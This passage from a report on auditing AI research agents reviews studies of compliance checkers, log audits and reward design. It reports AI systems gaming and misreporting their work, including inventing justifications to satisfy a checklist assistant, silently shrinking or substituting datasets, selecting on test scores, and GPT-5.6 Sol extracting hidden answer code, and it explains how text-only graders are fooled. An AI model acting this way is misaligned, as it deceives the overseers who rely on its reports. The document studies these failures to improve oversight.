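The questions need a flow diagram too, with separate counts for each system. If the agent dropped 20 questions that the winning variant had refused to answer, that variant's score would rise from 730 out of 1,000 (73.0%) to 730 out of 980 (74.5%) with no more correct answers. A row for excluded questions, with reasons, would let readers see this.

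### How accurately language models check compliance

Checking a trial report by hand can take hours, so several groups have tested whether language models can do it, some with good results. Srinivasan and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged 84% of items correctly on 50 trials that people had already labelled. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) reports 85% on abstracts for the best combination of model and instructions. Luo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 agreed with published human assessments on CONSORT-AI 86.5% of the time.

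These percentages make the models look better than they are, because most reports comply with most items. The figures from Srinivasan and colleagues imply that about three-quarters of the items in their 50 trials met the standard, so a program that always answered "met" would have scored about 75%. A fairer measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) compared 16 models with expert consensus on 5,550 items from 150 trials. The highest kappa was 0.28, and GPT-5 reached 0.26.

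The errors also affect items that matter a great deal for agents. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded four items from their large survey because the model could not assess them reliably, including changes to a trial's methods and outcomes. When a report mentioned no change, the model often concluded that the authors had failed to report one. A human reader can't tell from such a report either whether nothing changed or the authors hid a change. A supervisor can require the agent to write "no changes" where that is true, and then compare the report with the plan.

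Different models also score the same trial reports differently. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models on 20 trial reports. The average compliance score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a journal had required 90%, five trials would have passed on ChatGPT-4o's scores and none on the other models' scores. The models agreed almost completely on whether a report gave the scientific background, but differed widely on whether it gave losses and exclusions, which belong in the flow diagram. No human scored these trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

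People also disagree about such items. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.53 on allocation concealment. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with five human reviewers and the original authors on 17 rheumatology papers, using STROBE, a checklist for observational studies. Overall agreement was 85%. The models matched the humans completely on standard formatting elements, but on complex questions of method, some pairs of raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

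Reports written by an agent may be especially likely to get a lenient assessment. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) used a checklist based on TRIPOD+AI to guide an agent's writing and to evaluate its three reports. A language model gave the reports an average score of 96%, and human evaluators gave them 82%. The model accepted a statement that the code was "available upon request", but the human evaluators wanted a public link. The model also missed incorrect descriptions of figures.

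A supervisor who uses a model as a checker should choose the model before the study begins, because an agent that can pick its own checker has an incentive to pick the most lenient one. The supervisor could measure the checker's accuracy by deleting one required statement from each of 20 complete reports and counting how many of the omissions it detects. If a script can answer a question from the files, the supervisor should use the script instead of a language model.

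### Invented justifications at NeurIPS 2024

An early experiment showed that a checker that reads only text is easily fooled. For the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an optional assistant, built on GPT-4, to use before submission. For each checklist question, it read the paper and the authors' answer and justification, then either reported no significant concerns or recommended improvements. Reviewers never saw its output.

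The checklist assistant processed 234 submissions. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. However, of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The assistant recommended improvements on at least 8 of the 15 questions for every submission, so its warnings did little to distinguish good reporting from poor. When authors submitted a paper twice, more than half of the justifications they changed at least doubled in length. Some of the added text was useful detail, but longer justifications don't necessarily mean a better paper.

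Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether invented justifications could win approval. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers. It had three attempts and received the assistant's feedback after each. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Sometimes the model described computer hardware that the paper never mentioned, or made up a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these inventions full marks.

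Newer models might detect that the hardware appears nowhere in the paper. But no model could detect a false web address without opening it, and this assistant couldn't open links. A supervisor should treat a justification as a claim to check and limit how often an agent can revise its answers after seeing the checker's objections.

### AI authors and their own checklists

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, applied checklists to research written mainly by AI. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Every paper had to name an AI system as first author and include two checklists, one adapted from NeurIPS and one on how much of the work AI had done. The organisers received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete and accepted 48.

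In the second checklist, authors estimated the AI's share of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. In 23% of submissions, they reported that AI had done at least 95% of every stage. The figure was 15% among accepted papers, which may mean that human involvement improved the work. These estimates are self-reported, and a team that wanted to show off its agent had a reason to understate its own contribution.

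Bianchi and colleagues do not report checking whether the checklist answers were true, but they did check the references with a program that searched the web for each cited work. The program found every reference in 111 of the 253 complete submissions (44%) and could not find at least one in each of the other 142. Some of the unfound references may exist, but the result suggests that many papers contained invented sources even though their authors had completed a checklist on sound research practice.

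The AI reviewers could not replace an audit either. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers averaged 2.3 from GPT-5 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones. A complete list of the experiments would have helped settle that question.

The organisers published the papers, checklists and reviews, so other researchers could still audit the answers. They could start with the papers marked "Yes" on the question about open code and check how many link to code that matches the paper.

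## Research logs, re-running the code and repeating the study

If an agent hands over its code and data along with its report, other people can test the result itself. The easiest test is to re-run the code on the same data. Rebuilding the analysis takes more work, because someone who has not seen the code has to write a new version from the agent's description. Repeating the study on new data usually takes the most work. The first two tests show whether a result is reproducible, and the third shows whether it is replicable.

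| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the code | Invented numbers, missing files, results that change from run to run | Errors in the code or data, and lucky selection |
| Rebuild the analysis | Errors in the code, and steps missing from the description | Errors in the data, and lucky selection |
| Repeat the study on new data | Results that came from luck or selection | Errors in any code that the repeat reuses, and flaws in the design |

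Suppose the agent in the example study gave the baseline 20 seconds to answer each question but gave its variants 60. With 60 seconds, the baseline would have got 718 questions right instead of 700. Anyone who re-runs the agent's code will get 700 and 730, as reported, because both time limits are in the code. Someone who rebuilds the comparison will probably give the two systems equal time and find a gap of only 12 questions. Repeating the study on new questions with the agent's own code would give the variant the same unfair advantage.

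### What a successful re-run proves

Reproducibility standards include a description of the computing set-up because code often depends on software the author forgot to list, or on folders that exist only on the author's computer. CodeOcean, a platform for sharing research code, therefore requires authors to deposit the whole computing environment in a form that others can run. A supervisor can hold an agent to the same standard by copying its files to a clean machine and requiring that one command regenerate every number in the report. If the code were run on the agent's own machine, a leftover file could hide a missing step.

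But a successful run doesn't mean the agent carried out the study it described. *Beyond Execution* (2026) reports tests on 30 reproduction tasks, where the most common failures were incomplete execution (53.3%) and "silent protocol degradation" (20.0%), in which the agent weakens the planned procedure without reporting it. Checking that the program finished without an error would not have caught either failure.

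Re-running faulty code also reproduces its errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) asked teams of researchers to reproduce results from published social science. The organisers already knew that some of the studies contained coding errors, such as wrongly merged datasets, but they had still reproduced the selected results beforehand with only minor changes, such as corrected file paths.

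*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) separates three jobs for an auditor of scientific work: checking the code, checking that the result follows from the code, and checking the data. Re-running the code checks only that the result follows from it.

### Two AI scientist systems and an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined what AI research systems do between receiving an instruction and producing a finished paper. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out whole studies, with language models available in 2025. Current agents may make fewer errors than these systems did.

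The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule combines several conditions, for example that the row has exactly three triangles and that its fourth shape is red. The system must develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

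One experiment tested whether the systems improperly used the test data. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels.

Neither system peeked at the test data in its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the dataset. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, a difference that chance could explain. In another run, it invented a dataset. The logs record faster training or prototyping as the reason, but neither run's paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the dataset in five runs, and in three of them it reported a perfect score, which was impossible on the real test set. Its papers also sometimes omitted the substitution.

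Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers should base this choice on separate validation data, not the test set. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores alone. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

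| System | Test scores | Chose the candidate best in training | Chose the candidate worst in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Each row covers 200 choices. The reversal was artificial, since a method that does best on validation data will seldom do worst on similar test data. But it makes it clear that test scores influenced the choice. The example agent made the same mistake when it picked the best of 50 variants using the same questions on which it then reported results. Developers can prevent this by hiding the test scores from the part of the system that chooses the method.

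The systems also made arbitrary choices that a reader could mistake for considered ones. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a selection, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time. Easy datasets made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best previous scores and 18.0% when it could not. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering measures of accuracy, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

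### What an audit of the logs is worth

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could detect four flaws: choosing unsuitable datasets, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of accuracy, and selecting on test results. For each flaw they assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

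Some of these flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For data leakage, they changed the code to train on the test data and edited the log to match. The edited log always contains a trace of the flaw, which a natural flaw might not leave. The auditor did best on leakage (80%) and worst on selection (70%), the flaw that matters most in the example study.

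The reliability of an auditor's verdict also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 400 of 1,000 studies are flawed. With logs and code, the auditor detects 78.3% of flawed studies and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones, so it flags 313 flawed studies and 180 sound ones. A flagged study has a 64% chance (313 of 493) of being flawed. Of the 507 studies it passes, 87 (17%) are flawed. With the paper alone, the auditor detects 47% of flawed studies and wrongly flags 44.3% of sound ones, so a flagged study has a 41% chance of being flawed, barely above the 40% chance before the audit.

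| Studies that are flawed | Flagged, with logs and code | Not flagged, with logs and code | Flagged, paper alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 3% | 11% |
| 40% | 64% | 17% | 41% |
| 80% | 91% | 55% | 81% |

The last three columns give the chance, after the audit, that a study is flawed. The bottom row may be realistic for difficult work, since most agent submissions in *Into the Unknown* failed its integrity checks. At that rate, more than half of the studies that pass would still be flawed.

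The audit is therefore more useful for choosing which studies to read than for judging whether their findings are correct. If 40% of studies are flawed, the 493 flagged studies will include 313 flawed ones, compared with about 197 in a random selection of the same size. These figures assume one verdict per study. If a supervisor ran all four checks on every study and the checks' errors were independent, about 77% of sound studies would get at least one false alarm.

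A newer model may do better, which a supervisor can check by planting flaws in some of the agent's own studies.

### What the log reveals about the example study

Suppose the log of the example study contains these entries.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | The baseline answers 1,000 questions with a 20-second limit and gets 700 right. |
| 10:25 | The agent raises the limit to 60 seconds. |
| 10:30 | The agent starts the first of 50 variants. |
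| 16:55 | Variant 37 has the highest score, 730. |
| 17:05 | The agent runs variant 37 again with different random numbers and gets 721. |
| 17:20 | The agent writes a report that gives the score as 730. |

The log shows the number of variants, the unequal time limits and a second run that the agent left out. The supervisor can now run the baseline with the longer limit. If the baseline gets 718 right, the lead falls from 30 questions to 12, or to about 8 if the supervisor averages the variant's two runs. The supervisor can do all this without judging the agent's motives. The agent may have raised the limit because some answers were timing out, and forgotten to run the baseline again.

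The order of events in the log shows that the agent saw the scores before it chose the winner, but the log cannot establish whether the remaining lead is due to chance.

### How well agents re-run published studies

Re-running studies takes time and money. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editors of the American Economic Association. Agents could make re-running studies routine, if they do it reliably.

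*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents received the original data and code, without names or titles, and had to reproduce specific published results. Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) got 93.4% of tasks right and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex often failed to get the code running, for instance because a software package was missing, whereas Claude Code fixed such problems every time.

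These results are much better than agents' scores on earlier benchmarks. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which covers computer science, social science and medicine, the best agent scored 19% in 2024, and a later one reached 51.1%. The best score on REPRO-Bench, where agents judge how far a social science paper's findings reproduce, was 36.6%. The comparison somewhat favors the newer agents because, apart from ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that had come out identically in three manual runs.

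Those ten tasks lacked the necessary data or code, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. When the agents had only the files, both recognised this every time. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that data or code was missing.

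The researchers also told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the paper's. With this instruction, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The agents had the paper in this condition too, so the paper alone seems to account for Claude Code's lower accuracy, while Codex did worse with the added instruction. These figures are rough because they come from ten tasks with three runs each. Even so, a supervisor should not give the reported result to the agent that checks it.

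Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the social science part of CORE-Bench when they could see the papers' titles and authors. Without those details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or inferred some answers from the identifying details, but the study cannot show how many.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce a paper's results without the original code. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science that human reviewers had already found fully reproducible. A language model extracted the description of the methods and blanked out the numbers in the tables. The agents received the description, the empty tables and the data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. In early versions of the experiment, agents that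 could see the results often copied them.

Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent's estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the original estimates in over 80% of cases, using the original standard errors. These figures exclude effects for which the agent produced no number, about a fifth of the total on average.

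Many failures came from gaps in the papers. One paper did not state which code in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while another agent correctly assumed 200. An AI judge attributed the largest share of discrepancies to such gaps, but people who audited a sample of 49 of its explanations confirmed only 33 and were unsure about another ten.

Results also varied between runs of the same agent. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the exercise on 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors in 25% to 32% of these comparisons. One failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a study. A supervisor should commission several and look for the step where they diverge. If three rebuilds of the example study give both systems equal time and find a gap of 12 questions instead of the reported 30, the supervisor can trace the difference to the time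 limit.

### Finding errors as well as matching numbers

A checker may reproduce the published number and still miss a serious mistake. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, 288 researchers formed 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to reproduce results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers randomly assigned teams to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction. People in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

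| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The experiment took place in 2024, so the 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more useful. Both reproduced the results about equally often, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors. Perhaps people read the code less closely when ChatGPT handled part of it, though the experiment did not establish the reason. Across all the groups, teams missed an average of about 85% of the known errors, even with the code, the data and most of a day to check them.

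### Repeating the study

Testing on new questions can show whether the winning variant was lucky on the original 1,000, which re-running or rebuilding the code cannot. The low replication rates in psychology and cancer biology suggest that this check is worth the effort for important claims. To separate luck from coding errors, a supervisor can run both the agent's code and the rebuilt code on both sets of questions. For example, the variant's lead over the baseline might be as follows.

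| | Original 1,000 questions | New 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Rebuilt code | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

The rebuilt code lowers the lead by 1.8 points on both sets of questions, which suggests that the unequal time limits were the cause. New questions lower it by 0.9 points with either version of the code, as expected if the agent had picked a lucky variant. But chance alone could produce a difference of 0.9 points between samples of this size, so the supervisor would need more questions to be confident of that explanation. A repeat that used only the agent's code would have shown a lead of 2.1 points and seemed to confirm most of the gain.

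### What a log must contain and who should write it

For these checks to work, the log has to cover what the agent did, including the work it abandoned. It should contain:

- the full instructions, the version of every model, and the software and random numbers used;
- every command and every version of the code, with times, including runs that crashed;
- every data file that the agent opened, with the number of rows it used, so that a smaller or invented dataset stands out;
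- the raw answers and all scores, with a record of when the agent saw them;
- every change to the settings, the marking script or the plan;
- a link from each claim in the report to the run that supports it.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into research claims for AI auditors to find. In one case, they removed the report's warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The log contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

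*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a system that records such links as it works. The paper defines "claim drift" as an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. In an audit of three research topics, XCIENTIST's drift rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and were lower than those of three other systems in every comparison. The developers audited their own system, so an outside test would be more convincing.

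The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, should automatically record each action and store the record where the agent can't edit or delete it. A log written by the agent can leave out the same things as its report, such as the change of dataset that Agent Laboratory's papers omitted. The agent can add notes to explain its reasons, but the supervisor should treat these as unverified claims. The agent must not be able to run code outside this software, where its actions would go unrecorded.

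Scripts can then do some of the auditing. Kohler and colleagues scanned every file path and web address that their agents had used for signs of forbidden material, and had a language model review each run. They also looked for results that an agent had typed into its code instead of calculating. People inspected the suspicious runs.

Some flaws don't appear even in a complete log, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the agent's language model saw the test questions during training, the log will show the agent answering correctly without opening the answer key.

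## What the rules miss and what happens when following them is rewarded

An agent can report honestly, supply code that re-runs and still produce poor research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) documented two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the submissions to review the agents' papers. The submissions were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

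### Two honest papers that the reviewers rejected

One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tabular data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate computing budget, and several AI reviewers to consult. Both agents handled the engineering without help. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("reject") and the tabular-data paper got a 1 ("strong reject").

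The agents behaved well by most methodology norms. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when tests contradicted them, and they provided a script to regenerate all the results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. Both reviewers considered the discussion of limitations adequate. Seven of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected p-hacking or selective reporting.

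The reviewers objected to the research itself. Viet Nguyen complained that one agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that the problem couldn't be detected from inside the model. David Africa thought that the other agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that its measurements might be circular, since it trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

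Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the logs:

- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to flaws in the design. When AI reviewers objected, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
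- Failure to abandon dead ends. The data-table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.
- Instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

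The verdicts in the table are this report's interpretation of the account by Kirgis and colleagues, who did not examine which norms would have caught these failures.

| Failure | Preregistration | Statistical convention | Checklist | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Only if an expert reviews the plan | Partly: a power calculation exposes tests that are too small | Partly: it reveals how the agent chose its data | No |
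| Uncreative responses | No | No | No | No |
| Failure to abandon dead ends | No, though it records what the agent dropped | Partly: it can show that the agent rejected an idea on weak evidence | No | No |
| Poor awareness of resources | Partly, if the plan includes a time budget | No | Partly, if it asks what the agent left unspent | No |
| Instruction drift | Partly: it exposes departures from the plan | No | Yes, for page limits and required reviews | No |

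A re-run catches none of these failures because the results were reproducible. The most useful norm would probably have been a minimum level of statistical power for negative conclusions. If the agent in the example study used only 100 questions to test a variant that was truly 3 points better, it would miss the improvement about nine times in ten. A verdict rule that allows "inconclusive" would stop the agent from reporting such a miss as evidence against the variant. But even a powerful test of six approaches provides little evidence about a seventh, and recognizing that takes knowledge of the field.

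Preregistration did not make the research good either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table study with another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent preregistered its hypotheses, reported a negative finding and used real data, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial data. But its tests were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

The norms could have caught some smaller problems. Nguyen noticed that the main text and the appendix described different alarm rules. Comparing the report with the code should settle which rule was used. The agent had also written its own version of a rival method whose code was public, so a supervisor could have rerun the comparison using the original code.

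Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who knew that an AI had written them may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so the low scores were probably not just a matter of taste.

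### The case for rewarding compliance

Both agents acknowledged their instructions at first and later ignored some of them. Training might instill the norms more firmly than a prompt does, but safety is the more important argument for rewarding compliance.

Suppose the agent in the example study widens its variant's lead by giving it more time per question than the baseline. Training that rewards the score reinforces this trick even if nobody notices it, and would also reinforce a trick too complicated for anyone to understand. If training instead rewards only steps that a grader approves under written norms, the agent gets no reward for the unequal time limits, however much they raise the score. The agent also has no reason to try 50 variants and hide 49, because it gets the same reward for an honest null result as for a positive one.

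Under this kind of process-based supervision, an agent can learn only strategies that someone could recognise and approve. This excludes some good ideas that no norm covers, but it also prevents the agent from acquiring a habit merely because that habit happened to score well.

The argument holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the result at all. A grader who is more generous to exciting findings would violate this condition. The grader's approval must also depend on what the agent did, not on how the agent described it.

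### The case against it

In practice, a grader often sees only what the agent wrote about its work. Training then rewards whatever looks compliant to that grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery, or statements that the answer meets the criteria. Random noise tends to average out over many training examples, but bias does not. Training raises the total score by increasing quality or bias, whichever is easier to change. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the quality.

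Uesato and colleagues argued that an agent judged on its steps gains nothing by tampering with the result. However, the agent then has an incentive to seek the grader's approval of those steps. Publishing the norms makes this easier, because the agent can read what the grader will look for. An agent trained on CONSORT scores could learn that it earns credit for saying treatment assignments were concealed, even if they were not.

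Defenders can reply that honest compliance is sometimes the easiest way to look compliant. If the software that runs the agent records every variant it tries, and a script compares the agent's list with that record, the agent can pass only by listing every variant. The dispute is therefore about whether faking compliance with a particular norm is easier than complying. Faking is likely to be easier for a paragraph on limitations, but unlikely to be easier for a plan that the supervisor stored before releasing the data.

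### Models trained on research rubrics

The best evidence for rewarding compliance comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of published papers. A copy of the model from before training graded each plan against the criteria, which the model in training did not see, and against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria that the plan satisfied.

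Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They judged it sounder in 73% of comparisons and more likely to lead to good results in 73%, but clearer to carry out in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

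The same experiment also provides evidence for the critics. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising while those from a stronger model not used in training began to diverge. Goel and colleagues found that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the grader. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while the stronger model rated them as less so. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. In early trials, plans had also grown much longer, because a longer plan touches on more criteria and language models tend to favour long answers. The researchers stopped this by limiting plans to 750 words.

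Training a smaller model to imitate reference plans worked worse, and the share of criteria it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model copied the plans' style, down to the first word, but stopped following explicit requirements. The reference plans were often vague, so this may not be a fair test of imitation, but it shows that a model can learn the style of approved work without the substance.

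Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study measures what experts expected to work. Its criteria were also hidden and specific to each goal, unlike methodology norms, which are public and general. When the researchers rewarded a small model using only the general guidelines, it satisfied 20.9% of the criteria, compared with 29.7% when they also used the goal-specific criteria. Rewarding compliance with general norms alone might therefore achieve less than the headline result suggests.

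Later work describes similar problems in other tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites cases of models writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls.

### Unsound papers that AI reviewers accept

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones, and that participants liked the AI reviews on technical points but did not consider them a replacement for human reviews.

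In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reviewers can recognise a paper with no research behind it. They had GPT-5 write papers with invented results, using one or more of five kinds of manipulation. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers, with the acceptance threshold set to match a real conference's 32% acceptance rate as closely as possible.

| Manipulation | Papers accepted | Papers with at least one integrity warning |
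|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable comparisons, without error ranges in the main table | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Precise p-values, error bars and promised links to code or data | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 51.7% |

With a looser threshold, the acceptance rate for papers with extraordinary gains reached 82%. The papers with p-values and error bars imitated compliance with statistical and reproducibility norms, and the AI reviewers accepted them much more often than the papers that left error ranges out of the main table. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the p-values and error bars may not explain the whole gap.

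Reviewer models also accepted papers they had flagged as suspect. When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper with invented statistics, it still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance 52% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then told the models to check explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Those figures combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. o3 detected fabrication with 67% accuracy, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

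*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) stresses that AI reviewers made these decisions, not a conference. Newer AI reviewers may also be harder to fool. But GPT-5 wrote the papers without feedback from the reviewers, and an agent trained against their scores would have many chances to learn what they miss.

### Cheating that made a measurement unusable

METR, which evaluates AI models, found that rule-breaking badly distorted its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes half the time. According to METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model the organisation had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

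When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

This supports the argument for rewarding steps, since the model could raise its score by finding the answer instead of solving the task. But METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallowed, so a written rule alone was not enough to prevent it. METR adds that it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Rewarding the absence of visible violations could teach models to do this. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this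 did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result for Kirgis and colleagues. A single run can't establish much, but good conduct on one kind of task clearly doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test that put agents in integrity dilemmas, in which 34.2% of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. A supervisor could include a few such dilemmas among an agent's ordinary tasks.

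### How strongly each use of a norm encourages imitation

A supervisor can instruct an agent to follow a norm, require compliance before accepting its work, or reward it for complying. What the agent gains by only appearing to comply depends on which of these the supervisor does.

| Use | What the appearance of compliance earns | What increases the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Usually nothing directly | Earlier training to please whoever reads the report |
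| Gate | Acceptance of one study | Repeated attempts and detailed feedback |
| Reward | A lasting change in how the agent behaves | More training, and a grader that sees only text |

Instructions put the least pressure on agents to game the rules, but the agents in the NeurIPS experiment ignored several of theirs. A gate that reports must pass creates more pressure. If the gate wrongly passes 10% of flawed reports and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits ten versions of a flawed report has a 65% chance of getting one through. Feedback raises the chance further. For example, one model invented justifications to satisfy the NeurIPS checklist assistant.

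Rewarding an agent for passing a check puts the most pressure on that check, because training repeats the search for ways to pass many times and keeps what worked. The agent then carries those habits into studies that nobody is grading. A check used only to decide which reports are accepted can also become a reward without anyone intending it, if a company trains its next model on reports that passed or keeps whichever version of the agent passes most often.

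### Safeguards and their costs

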